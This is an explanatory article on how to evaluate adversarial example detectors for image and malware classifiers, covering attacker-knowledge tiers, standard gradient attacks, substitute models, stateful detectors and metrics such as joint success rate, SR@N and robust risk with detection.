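# How to evaluate adversarial example detectors: attacker knowledge, success criteria and metrics

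## What a detector does and what a test of it must measure

An adversarial example detector screens the inputs to a machine-learning classifier and rejects those that someone seems to have altered to make the classifier err. Researchers have studied such alterations most in images, so most of the vocabulary for testing detectors comes from image classification.

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and computes a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer, the label, is the class with the highest probability. Papers in this literature often use three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers do very well on pictures that nobody has tampered with. For example, the MNIST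 network used in Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) labelled 99.4% of the digits correctly.

### Small changes within a stated limit

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The usual illustration, which appears in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy demonstrated the attack on an ImageNet classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), changing each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

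They explain why such a small change is enough with a short calculation. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With ε at 8/255, the total moves by about 96 times the average weight, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

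The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, or ε, and the evaluator must specify how to measure distance for it to have a meaning. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changed.

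These measures permit different changes. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of 1.74. Changing one value from its minimum to its maximum gives a distance of 1 on both. An L2 budget of 1 therefore allows the single large change and forbids the faint overall shift, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 does the reverse. A budget can also be too large to be useful. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the distances matches human perception exactly. In some fields, the size of the change doesn't matter. Someone disguising malware, for example, only needs the altered program to still do its damage.

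The attacker accepts any wrong label in an untargeted attack, but chooses a specific one beforehand in a targeted attack. Evaluators often start only from images that the classifier labels correctly, because otherwise an untargeted attack on a classifier that is right 80% of the time would "succeed" on the other 20% of images without changing them.

### Four standard attacks

Most attacks follow a gradient. A classifier's training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows, for each value, which direction of change would raise the loss and how quickly. Four attacks built on gradients recur in detector evaluations, here roughly from weakest to strongest:

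- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient), so that every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), ranks pixels by how strongly they push the output towards a chosen wrong class and alters the most influential ones until the label changes.
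- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, usually from a random starting point, and pulls the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that yields the chosen label, by minimising the squared L2 distance plus c times a penalty that falls as the wrong class overtakes the others, with the constant c balancing the two terms (versions for L0 and L∞ also exist).

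The order of the last two is loose because PGD maximizes the model's loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises evaluators to start with PGD for L∞ limits and the Carlini-Wagner attack for L2 limits, and warns that no attack is the strongest against every model.

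Weak attacks perform much worse than strong ones. In Carlini and Wagner's 2016 tests on ImageNet, FGSM could push every image into some wrong class but reached a randomly chosen class only 2% of the time, while their own L∞ attack reached it every time. JSMA succeeds on small images but changes more pixels than necessary, averaging 58 on CIFAR-10 compared with 13 for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. The choice of attack also changes how good a defence looks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured one CIFAR-10 network at 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten points.

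### Why researchers turned to detection

Most defenders first aimed to make the classifier give the right label despite the adversarial change. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues divided possible defences into detecting adversarial inputs and improving training. They called detection an open problem and were more hopeful about improving training.

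Goodfellow and colleagues added correctly labeled FGSM examples to the training of an MNIST network, a method now known as adversarial training, and the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the test used the same attack as the training. When Mądry and colleagues later trained networks on FGSM examples with large perturbations, the networks had no resistance to PGD.

Defensive distillation was another defense that seemed promising early on, and its failure explains some of the caution in later work. The defender trains one network, then trains a second of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their final scores by a large constant, often 100, before converting them to probabilities. In use, the second network skips the division, so its scores are roughly 100 times too large. This pushes the probabilities almost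 exactly to 0 or 1 and makes the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Existing attacks relied on this gradient, and their success rate dropped from 95% to 0.5%. The adversarial examples still existed, however. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of images. Their stronger attacks, published soon after, succeeded on every image.

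In 2017 Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and that recent work had turned to detection because of this difficulty. They counted ten detection schemes, proposed in seven papers over about a year. The PGD adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues presented the same year was a real advance, but their CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of attacked images. Its accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 87.3% compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training.

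Detection looked easier than classifying adversarial examples correctly. A detector need not work out that an image classified as a gibbon is really a panda; it only has to flag the image as suspicious. Detection is also useful in its own right. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, pointed out that a malware writer may need only one version that gets past a classifier, and can keep trying. An operator who detects the failed attempts may be able to block that client before an attempt succeeds.

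### A score, a threshold and four outcomes

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. For example, the system of Xu and colleagues simplifies the picture, by cutting the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified version. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (complete disagreement). Suppose a two-class classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.2 and 0.8 for the simplified picture. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so with a threshold of 1.0 the system rejects the input. Other detectors get their score from a second neural network trained to recognise tampering, or from a statistical estimate of how typical the input is. With an estimate of typicality, low scores are suspicious, so the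 detector rejects inputs that score below the threshold.

If the detector's score is below the threshold, the system outputs the classifier's label. If the score is above it, the system withholds the label, and what it does next depends on the setting. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base. An online service might alert its operator or block the sender. The drawback of rejection is that some of the rejected inputs will be legitimate.

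That leaves four possible outcomes. The detector can flag an adversarial example (a true positive) or let it through (a false negative), and it can flag a benign input (a false positive) or let it through (a true negative). The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. The table shows invented counts for one detector, tested on 200 adversarial examples and 1,000 benign images at three thresholds.

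| Threshold | Adversarial, flagged | Adversarial, passed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 190 | 10 | 120 | 880 | 95% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 160 | 40 | 50 | 950 | 80% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 990 | 45% | 1% |

All three rows use the same detector and images. Raising the threshold flags fewer benign inputs but misses more attacks. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each row of the table is one point on it. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A detector that flags inputs at random gives a straight diagonal line between these points, and a good detector's curve lies well above that line.

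The counts depend on which images are classed as adversarial. Attacks sometimes fail, leaving an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly. Xu and colleagues separated these failed adversarial examples from both the successful ones and the benign images. Flagging a failed example is hardly a false alarm, since someone did tamper with the image, but missing one does no harm. Unless stated otherwise, their detection rates cover only successful examples. A rate that covers both successful and failed examples measures something different, even if it is also called a detection rate.

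### Three decisions for the evaluator

The evaluator has to establish what the attacker knows before interpreting these numbers. That knowledge can range from nothing about the detector to all its parameters. The table doesn't show whether the 200 adversarial examples came from an attacker who was unaware of the detector or from one who designed each image to evade it.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts, 120 of them fool the classifier, and the detector flags 90 of those 120. The detector's catch rate on pictures that fooled the classifier is 75%. The attacker's success rate against the classifier and detector together is 15%, because 30 of the 200 attempts fooled the classifier and were not flagged.

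The last choice is the metric, which can be the TPR at one stated FPR, the whole curve, or a summary such as the area under it (AUC). The detector in the table has a detection rate of 95% if its operator can tolerate rejecting 120 of every thousand benign images, but 45% if the operator can tolerate rejecting only ten.

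## Stating what the attacker knows

An attacker with a copy of the detector can keep adjusting an image until it gets past both the classifier and the detector, so before running any attack, the evaluator has to write down what the attacker knows.

### Three tiers of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know about the detector:

- A zero-knowledge attacker makes adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier and does not know that a detector is in place.
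- A limited-knowledge attacker knows that a detector guards the classifier, what type it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector's parameters, and can use them to evade the classifier and the detector at the same time.

Suppose the detector is a second neural network that the defender trained to tell ordinary pictures from adversarial ones. The zero-knowledge attacker runs a standard attack on the classifier and submits the result. The limited-knowledge attacker cannot access the detector but could train a similar one. The perfect-knowledge attacker can compute the detector's score for any picture and which pixel changes would lower it.

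All three attackers have full access to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner give it even to the limited-knowledge attacker because they want to measure how much security the detector adds, and hiding the classifier would also add some. This rule has to change when a single network is both classifier and detector, as when Grosse and colleagues retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. The limited-knowledge attacker then has no access to the network's parameters, and the evaluator compares the result with the same attack on an ordinary classifier whose parameters are also hidden.

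### One vocabulary, several meanings

Carlini and Wagner credited all three tiers to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and describes only two. Its main test case is a classifier that separates malicious PDF files from harmless ones, so the classifier is itself the detector and there is no separate detector for the attacker to be unaware of. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows how the system turns a file into numbers, what type of classifier it uses and the trained model. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the first two but has neither the trained model nor its training data. Carlini and Wagner added the attacker who is unaware of the defence, although Carlini and colleagues repeated the attribution to the 2013 paper two years later.

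Biggio and Roli, two members of the PDF team, later used the term "zero-knowledge" for a different attacker. *Wild Patterns* (2017), their history of the field, applies it to someone who has no substantial knowledge of the classifier but can send it inputs and observe the answers. They add that even this attacker always knows something. A person who wants to fool a malware classifier, for example, has to know or find out whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour when it runs, because adding code that never runs would have no effect on a classifier that examines behaviour. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, by contrast, knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector.

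"Black-box" and "white-box" are easier to misread, because a reader may take them to describe access to the whole system. In *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image*, Kiani, Awan and colleagues (2021) tested a detector called Argos, which regenerates parts of a picture to fit the classifier's label and checks whether the results agree with the original. Their "black-box" attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know about the detector. They also call this setting "limited knowledge", though in Carlini and Wagner's terms it is zero knowledge.

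Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, assume a "white-box" attacker who knows everything about "the model under attack". Their detector attacks each incoming picture and counts the steps needed to change its label, on the theory that a picture that has only just crossed into a wrong class is easy to push out again. One version reached an AUC of 0.998 against Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10. Those examples targeted only the classifier, and the paper treats attacks on the detector separately. A reader who saw "white-box" beside the figure could easily mistake it for a perfect-knowledge result.

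| Source | Label | Attacker's knowledge of the classifier | Attacker's knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Zero-knowledge | Complete | None |
| Carlini and Wagner | Limited-knowledge, or black-box | Complete, if the detector is separate | Type and training method |
| Biggio and Roli | Zero-knowledge, or black-box | The task, the kind of features, answers to queries | No separate detector |
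| Carlini and colleagues | Black-box | None, apart from queries or training data | The general method |
| Kiani and colleagues | Black-box, or limited knowledge | Complete | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | White-box | Complete | Not specified |

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what a defender might reveal or hide, instead of redefining terms such as "grey-box". The list covers the model's architecture, its weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness at test time (the values drawn, or only their distribution), and whether the attacker can query the system and what it returns. An evaluator has to go through this list separately for the classifier and the detector. The resulting statement might be: "The attacker has the classifier's weights and knows that we trained a second network on PGD examples. The attacker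 does not have that network's weights or training images, but can submit 10,000 pictures and learn whether the system accepts each one." This takes longer to write than "grey-box", but it gives another researcher enough detail to build an attack.

### The order of the tests

Carlini and Wagner begin with a strong standard attack on the classifier alone and check whether the detector flags the results. If the detector misses them, the evaluation can stop, because attackers who know more can do the same thing. If it catches them, the evaluator assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge and attacks the classifier and detector together. The evaluator writes a new loss function that is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the image, then runs a strong iterative attack on it. Carlini and Wagner call choosing this function the hardest step.

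The limited-knowledge test comes last because it is informative only when the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded. The evaluator then knows that the detector fails when its parameters are public, and wants to find out whether keeping them private would prevent this. In the other cases, the result seems to follow from the earlier tests. An attacker who succeeded without knowing about the detector can still succeed after learning about it, and one who failed with every parameter in hand should still fail without them.

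The last inference holds only for the best possible attacker. A better informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can, by ignoring the extra information, so S(Z) ≤ S(L) ≤ S(P), where S(Z), S(L) and S(P) are the success rates of the best possible attack at zero, limited and perfect knowledge. But an evaluator measures one particular attack, which may be much less successful than the best. If it succeeds at a lower tier, the detector is also vulnerable at the higher ones, since a better informed attacker can repeat the same attack. Failure at perfect knowledge doesn't show that the detector is safe at limited knowledge, because a less informed attacker may use a different method that works better.

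Athalye and colleagues found such a reversal in a defence called thermometer encoding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000), which leaves an attacker without a usable gradient. The defence's designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack with full knowledge of the network. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. A perfect-knowledge attacker could have used those examples too, so 80% was too high for that tier. Athalye and colleagues then built a better perfect-knowledge attack and reduced accuracy to 30%. A reversal like this usually means that the attack with more knowledge failed for technical reasons, such as gradient masking.

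A transfer attack is therefore worth running even when the perfect-knowledge attack has failed, counting every image on which either attack succeeds. Suppose a perfect-knowledge attack beats the system on 20 of 100 images, and examples made on another network beat it on 33, including 8 of the same images. The perfect-knowledge attacker can use whichever method works on a given image, so that attacker's success rate is at least 45% (20 + 33 − 8).

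### Substitute models

A limited-knowledge attacker can't compute the gradient of a hidden detector, but can train a substitute and attack that instead. The method relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example for one model will often fool another model that performs the same task, even if the two have different designs and training data.

Biggio and colleagues describe the basic method for copying a system. The attacker collects data from a similar source, for example by intercepting network traffic or gathering spam elsewhere, and trains a classifier of the same type. If the attacker can query the real system, its answers are better training labels than the true ones, because the copy should reproduce the system's mistakes too.

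A substitute is reliable only near the data it learned from. An attack that simply follows its gradient can end up in a region that contains no real files, where the substitute and the target may disagree. Biggio and colleagues therefore had the attacker minimise

ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where ĝ(x) is the substitute's score for how malicious x looks, the xᵢ are n samples that the classifier labels legitimate, k is a function that is large when x lies close to xᵢ, and h sets how close is close. A larger λ pulls the altered file towards known harmless ones. The attacker may have to make more changes as a result, but has a better chance that the file will also fool the target.

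Carlini and Wagner simulated this situation by splitting the training set in half. The defender trained on one half and the attacker trained a substitute model on the other. The attacker then used full access to the substitute to create adversarial examples and tried them on the defender's system. On Grosse and colleagues' digit classifier with the extra class, 98% of the examples transferred, at an average L2 distance of 5.3 from the originals. The same procedure against an ordinary classifier also succeeded 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.1, so the defence increased the average distance by about 4%.

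Hiding the parameters hindered the attack more than the defence did. With direct access to the ordinary classifier, the attack needed an average distance of only 2.05. The changes in the transferred examples are also more noticeable than the 98% success rate suggests. Carlini and Wagner remark of another MNIST attack that people begin to notice the changes at a distance of 3.81. With a distance budget of 3, an evaluator would have reported a much lower success rate for both the defended and the ordinary classifier.

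Attackers can improve transfer by aiming for high confidence. The penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack has the form

max(highest other score − score of the chosen class, −κ),

using the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the chosen class draws level with its nearest rival. With κ = 20, it keeps falling until the chosen class leads by 20. Such an example lies deeper inside the wrong class, so it is more likely to stay there when the model changes slightly. Against a detector network attached to the classifier's inner layers, low-confidence examples made on a substitute detector transferred 84% of the time. High-confidence ones transferred 98% of the time, for 28% more distortion.

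The substitute can be crude. One detector in the same study measured how typical an input was by comparing it with the training images of its class. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training data and the attacker the remaining 5%, and the attack on MNIST still succeeded with no extra distortion.

In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as close to the defended model as possible, trained on the same data. They use the same data, which an attacker in the limited-knowledge setting lacks, because their main reason for testing transfer is to check whether a direct attack has missed something. They also suggest making examples that fool several substitutes at once.

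A low transfer rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because either a good detector or a bad substitute could cause it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a substitute needs training data much like the target's, and that building one for a large model is expensive. The evaluator needs to rule out a bad substitute before claiming that the detector is good.

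### What a defender may keep secret

Carlini and colleagues base their advice on Kerckhoffs' principle that a system's designer should assume the adversary knows how the system works. The principle dates from 1883 and is standard in computer security. Modern cryptographers follow it by publishing the encryption method and keeping only the key secret. A detector that is safe only while nobody knows its type fails this standard, and its type is hard to keep secret because staff leave, documents leak and researchers publish.

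The principle allows secret keys. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it.

A fixed list of numbers that the defender adds to every output fails as a secret. Suppose the classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the hidden numbers are +0.05, −0.02 and −0.03. The system returns 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. An attacker who has the classifier can compute the original probabilities and subtract them from the returned values, which reveals the secret after a single query. The defender can instantly draw new numbers, so the first condition holds, but the attacker can recover those with one more query.

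A hidden threshold has much the same weakness. Suppose a detector's scores run from 0 to 2, and an attacker can compute them and see which pictures the system rejects. The attacker can submit a picture that scores 1, then one that scores 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the result, and keep halving the range this way. After ten queries, the attacker knows the threshold to within 0.002.

Randomness qualifies as a secret if the detector draws it afresh for each query. Feinman and colleagues' detector, one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner examined, runs the network on a picture repeatedly (30 times in their tests), switching off a different random set of units each time. It flags the picture if the answers vary too much. The attacker knows this procedure but can't know which units will be off, even after learning which ones were off last time.

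That makes it a legitimate secret, though not necessarily a strong defence. The attacker can privately draw K random versions of the network and look for a picture that fools all of them, replacing the loss ℓ(x) with the sum ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_K(x). If K is large enough, the picture will probably also fool versions that the attacker never drew. Carlini and Wagner's attack of this kind succeeded 98% of the time. It had to change the pictures more, with the average distance rising from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still too small to notice. They considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

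Defenders tend to overestimate how much randomness helps. Xie and colleagues protected an ImageNet classifier by resizing and padding each picture at random, and thought it computationally impossible to attack many of the random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues did so by averaging over random choices during the attack. Accuracy fell from 32.8%, the lowest the designers had measured, to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

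It is unclear whether a defender can rely on keeping trained weights secret. The defender can replace them only by retraining, and the new detector may share the old one's weaknesses. The attacker also doesn't need the weights if adversarial examples made on a substitute model fool the detector. A defender who wants to rely on hidden weights should therefore show that these transfer attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues allow a defender to keep weights secret, but say that in any compelling threat model the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to make queries.

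### Queries and detectors with a memory

Query access varies in how much the system returns, which may be a full list of probabilities, only the winning label, or just a refusal when the detector fires. The defender can also limit the number of queries, which is reasonable because the defender can count and block them. A limit on the attacker's computing power is less reasonable, since the defender has no control over the attacker's computer. Athalye and colleagues reject such limits as artificial because an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one is no less of a threat.

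An attacker without the classifier's weights can still build an adversarial example by submitting many slightly different versions of a picture and watching how the answers change. According to Lee and colleagues, attacks that use only the top predicted label may need tens of thousands of very similar queries. Stateful detectors therefore record past queries and search them for suspicious sequences, instead of judging each input separately.

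Their 2026 detector works in two phases. The first reduces each picture to coarse brightness levels, using a hidden random number (a salt) and some random rounding, then compares randomly chosen patches with patches from earlier queries. If enough patches match, it groups the queries. This phase alone would also catch stills from a security camera, because they all look alike. The second phase therefore takes each group of at least 15 similar queries and tracks the probability of one class from query to query. The probabilities for camera stills should vary without a pattern, while an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which makes the probabilities statistically dependent on each other.

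Lee and colleagues mixed attack sequences into streams of thousands of ordinary images and camera stills. They report an average TPR of 1.00 over five attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with an FPR of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. Blacklight, an earlier stateful detector, had FPRs of 0.31 and 0.42 at its recommended settings. The paper describes FPR inconsistently, first as benign queries that the detector wrongly flags and later as the share of flagged queries that are benign.

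Their attack on Blacklight illustrates Kerckhoffs' principle. Blacklight also rounds pixel values to coarse levels, then compares hashes of short runs of pixels. The attacker changes one random pixel in each run by a full level, which changes almost every hash but leaves most of the image untouched. This defeated Blacklight even with a randomised salt. The attacker needed only the level size and run length, and could estimate both by trial and error.

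There is less evidence that the new detector's own secret works. Lee and colleagues tested the first phase against OARS, a published method that probes a stateful detector to learn how much random noise will get a query past it. No attack on their detector succeeded within 50,000 queries, while up to 55% succeeded against Blacklight on ImageNet. But attacks also failed every time against a version of the new detector without the salt and random rounding, so the comparison can't show that hidden randomness stopped them. OARS is also older than the detector, and the test did not cover the second phase. An attacker who knew about that phase might try to arrange the queries so that the probabilities showed no pattern.

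Stateful detection also depends on the classifier's weights staying secret. Any of Carlini and Wagner's three attackers could prepare an adversarial example offline and submit it once, so the detector would have no sequence of queries to find. Lee and colleagues therefore study only query-based attacks and exclude transfer attacks. Anyone evaluating a stateful detector should state how many queries and accounts the attacker has, because people have opened several accounts to get around detectors that track each account separately.

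### Is a zero-knowledge test ever enough?

Testing against attackers who know nothing about the detector is useful in practice because many real attackers don't know anything about it. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested an Android malware detector against five attackers, in increasing order of knowledge. The first two know nothing about the detector. One submits malware unchanged, and the other runs it through a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect honest programs from reverse engineering. The third imitates the statistics of harmless apps, which is more sophisticated than the usual practice of merging a malicious app with a harmless one. Demontis and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely ever to obtain the trained parameters, but they include one who has them to put an upper bound on the damage.

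Testing against an attacker unaware of the detector is also an easy way to rule out weak detectors. Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors they tested were much less effective than their designers believed, even against such an attacker. Athalye and colleagues rejected a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's neighbours are spaced, without needing an adaptive attack. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples that had been made with no detector in mind. The test rules out weak detectors only if the attack is strong, and this result suggests running the attack at several confidence levels, since raising the confidence requires no knowledge of the defence.

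Carlini and colleagues nevertheless reject zero knowledge as a threat model. Their 2019 guidelines call defending against such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" that in no way suggests a detector will survive further attacks. The guidelines explain that Carlini and Wagner included this tier in their 2017 study only to show that some defences failed even there. They add that the two regret not having made this explicit and discourage others from citing the study to support zero-knowledge testing. In 2021 Kiani and colleagues observed that most current defences still assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the defence mechanism.

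Attackers' ignorance of a defence doesn't last, which weakens the argument from real attackers. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting their text into images in 2005 to get around filters that analysed text. Filter makers responded by recognising known spam images and extracting text from suspicious ones, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Attackers can also use other people's tools instead of working out the defence themselves. Biggio and Roli mention phishing kits, which let people with little skill launch attacks that experts designed. Someone who uses a tool built to evade a particular detector is mounting an adaptive attack, even if they don't realise it.

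Failing a zero-knowledge test is enough to reject a detector. Passing supports only the claim that the detector catches a named attack when the attacker doesn't account for it. That may be useful to an operator who mainly wants to screen out careless reuse of published tools, but it doesn't establish robustness. Grosse and colleagues' classifier flagged 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of the defence, but when Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended network, the attack succeeded every time.

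## Defining success as fooling the classifier and the detector together

Carlini and Wagner's attack on Grosse and colleagues' digit classifier had to get a wrong digit label and also keep the image out of the extra class, which was reserved for adversarial examples. Any attack on a classifier with a detector has to do both, because the attacker gains nothing if the system withholds the wrong label or if the classifier still gives the right one.

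Let x be a clean image with correct label y, f the classifier, g the detector's score and τ its threshold. An altered image x′ is a joint success if it meets three conditions:

- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.
- f(x′) ≠ y, so the label is wrong. In a targeted attack the condition is f(x′) = t, where t is the label the attacker chose.
- g(x′) ≤ τ, so the detector does not flag the image.

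The joint success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds such an x′.

### Why two separate rates are not enough

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an evaluator runs two attacks on those 950.

| | Images attacked | Wrong label | Wrong label and flagged | Joint successes | TPR | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 950 | 940 | 752 | 188 | 80% | 19.8% |
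| Attack B | 950 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5.3% |

Attack A gets nearly four times as many images past both the classifier and the detector as attack B does, because attack B seldom fools the classifier. The detection rates alone make attack B look more dangerous, since the detector misses half of its adversarial examples and only a fifth of attack A's.

In this table, the joint success rate equals the classifier's error rate times (1 − TPR), which is 0.989 × 0.20 for attack A and 0.105 × 0.50 for attack B. This formula holds only if both rates come from the same attack and the TPR is measured only on images that fooled the classifier.

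Suppose instead that the TPR is computed over all altered images. An attack fools the classifier on 100 of 950 images, and the detector flags 475 of the 950, for a TPR of 50%. The detector may have flagged all, some or none of the 100 misclassified images, so the joint success rate could be anything from 0 to 10.5% (100/950). In general, with n altered images, E classifier errors and F flags, the number of joint successes lies between max(0, E − F) and min(E, n − F).

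Rates from two different attacks are even less informative. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, attacked their system through the classifier alone, through the detectors alone, and through both together. The first attack might produce errors that the detectors always catch, and the second might produce images that pass the detectors but are still classified correctly. Only a count of the images that fool both the classifier and the detectors gives the attacker's success rate.

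Yin and colleagues divided the number of images that were both mislabelled and accepted by the number of altered images. They called the result a false-positive rate because they treated clean images as the positives. Under the more common convention, where adversarial examples are the positives, it is a joint success rate. A reader who assumes that convention would mistake their figure for the share of benign inputs that the detector rejects.

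### Success at a stated false-positive rate

The joint success rate depends on the detector's threshold, since a detector that flags more inputs lets fewer attacks through. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) therefore reports the attack success rate at N (SR@N), which is the share of targeted attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector when the threshold gives a false positive rate of N percent. The evaluator sets the threshold on benign inputs before counting successes.

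Different combinations of classifier errors and detections can produce the same value. Here are three ways for 1,000 targeted attacks to reach an SR@5 of 94%:

| Reach the target label | Of these, flagged | Joint successes | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 0 | 940 | 0% |
| 970 | 30 | 940 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 6% |

The ambiguity hardly matters here, because the detector is nearly useless in all three cases. It matters more when the success rate is low. An SR@5 of 20% could mean that all 1,000 images reached the target label and the detector caught 800 of them, or that only 200 reached it and the detector caught none. In the second case, the rate is low because the classifier resisted the attack or the attack was poor. An evaluator making a claim about the detector should therefore publish how many images reached the target label and how many of those the detector caught, alongside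 SR@N.

### Robust risk with detection

SR@N describes what happens to attacked images and leaves the errors on clean ones to be reported elsewhere. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure that combines them. Write F(x) for the output of the whole system, which is either a label or ⊥, meaning that the system rejects the input. The robust risk with detection at distance ε is

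R = E [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ F(x) ≠ y or F(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that a single bad x̂ is enough for the system to fail on an image, and E is the average over images drawn from the test distribution. The system fails on an image if it mislabels or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts and mislabels at least one altered version within the budget. Without the condition on clean images, a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus the risk.

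Few papers on detectors report this number, but a reader can often bound it from the numbers they do report. The system fails on an image only if at least one of these things happens:

1. The classifier mislabels the clean image. The probability is the clean error.
2. The detector flags the clean image. The probability is the FPR.
3. The classifier labels the clean image correctly, but the attacker can find a joint success. The probability is at most the false-negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR, because the attack has to fool the classifier and then also escape the detector.

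The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

R ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error.

The 1,000 test images show how loose this bound is. The classifier mislabels 50 clean ones. Suppose the detector flags 50 clean images, 10 of which the classifier mislabels, and 12 of attack A's 188 successes start from images the detector flags when clean. The system then fails on 50 + 40 + 188 − 12 = 266 images, or 26.6%, while the bound is 5% + 20% + 5% = 30%.

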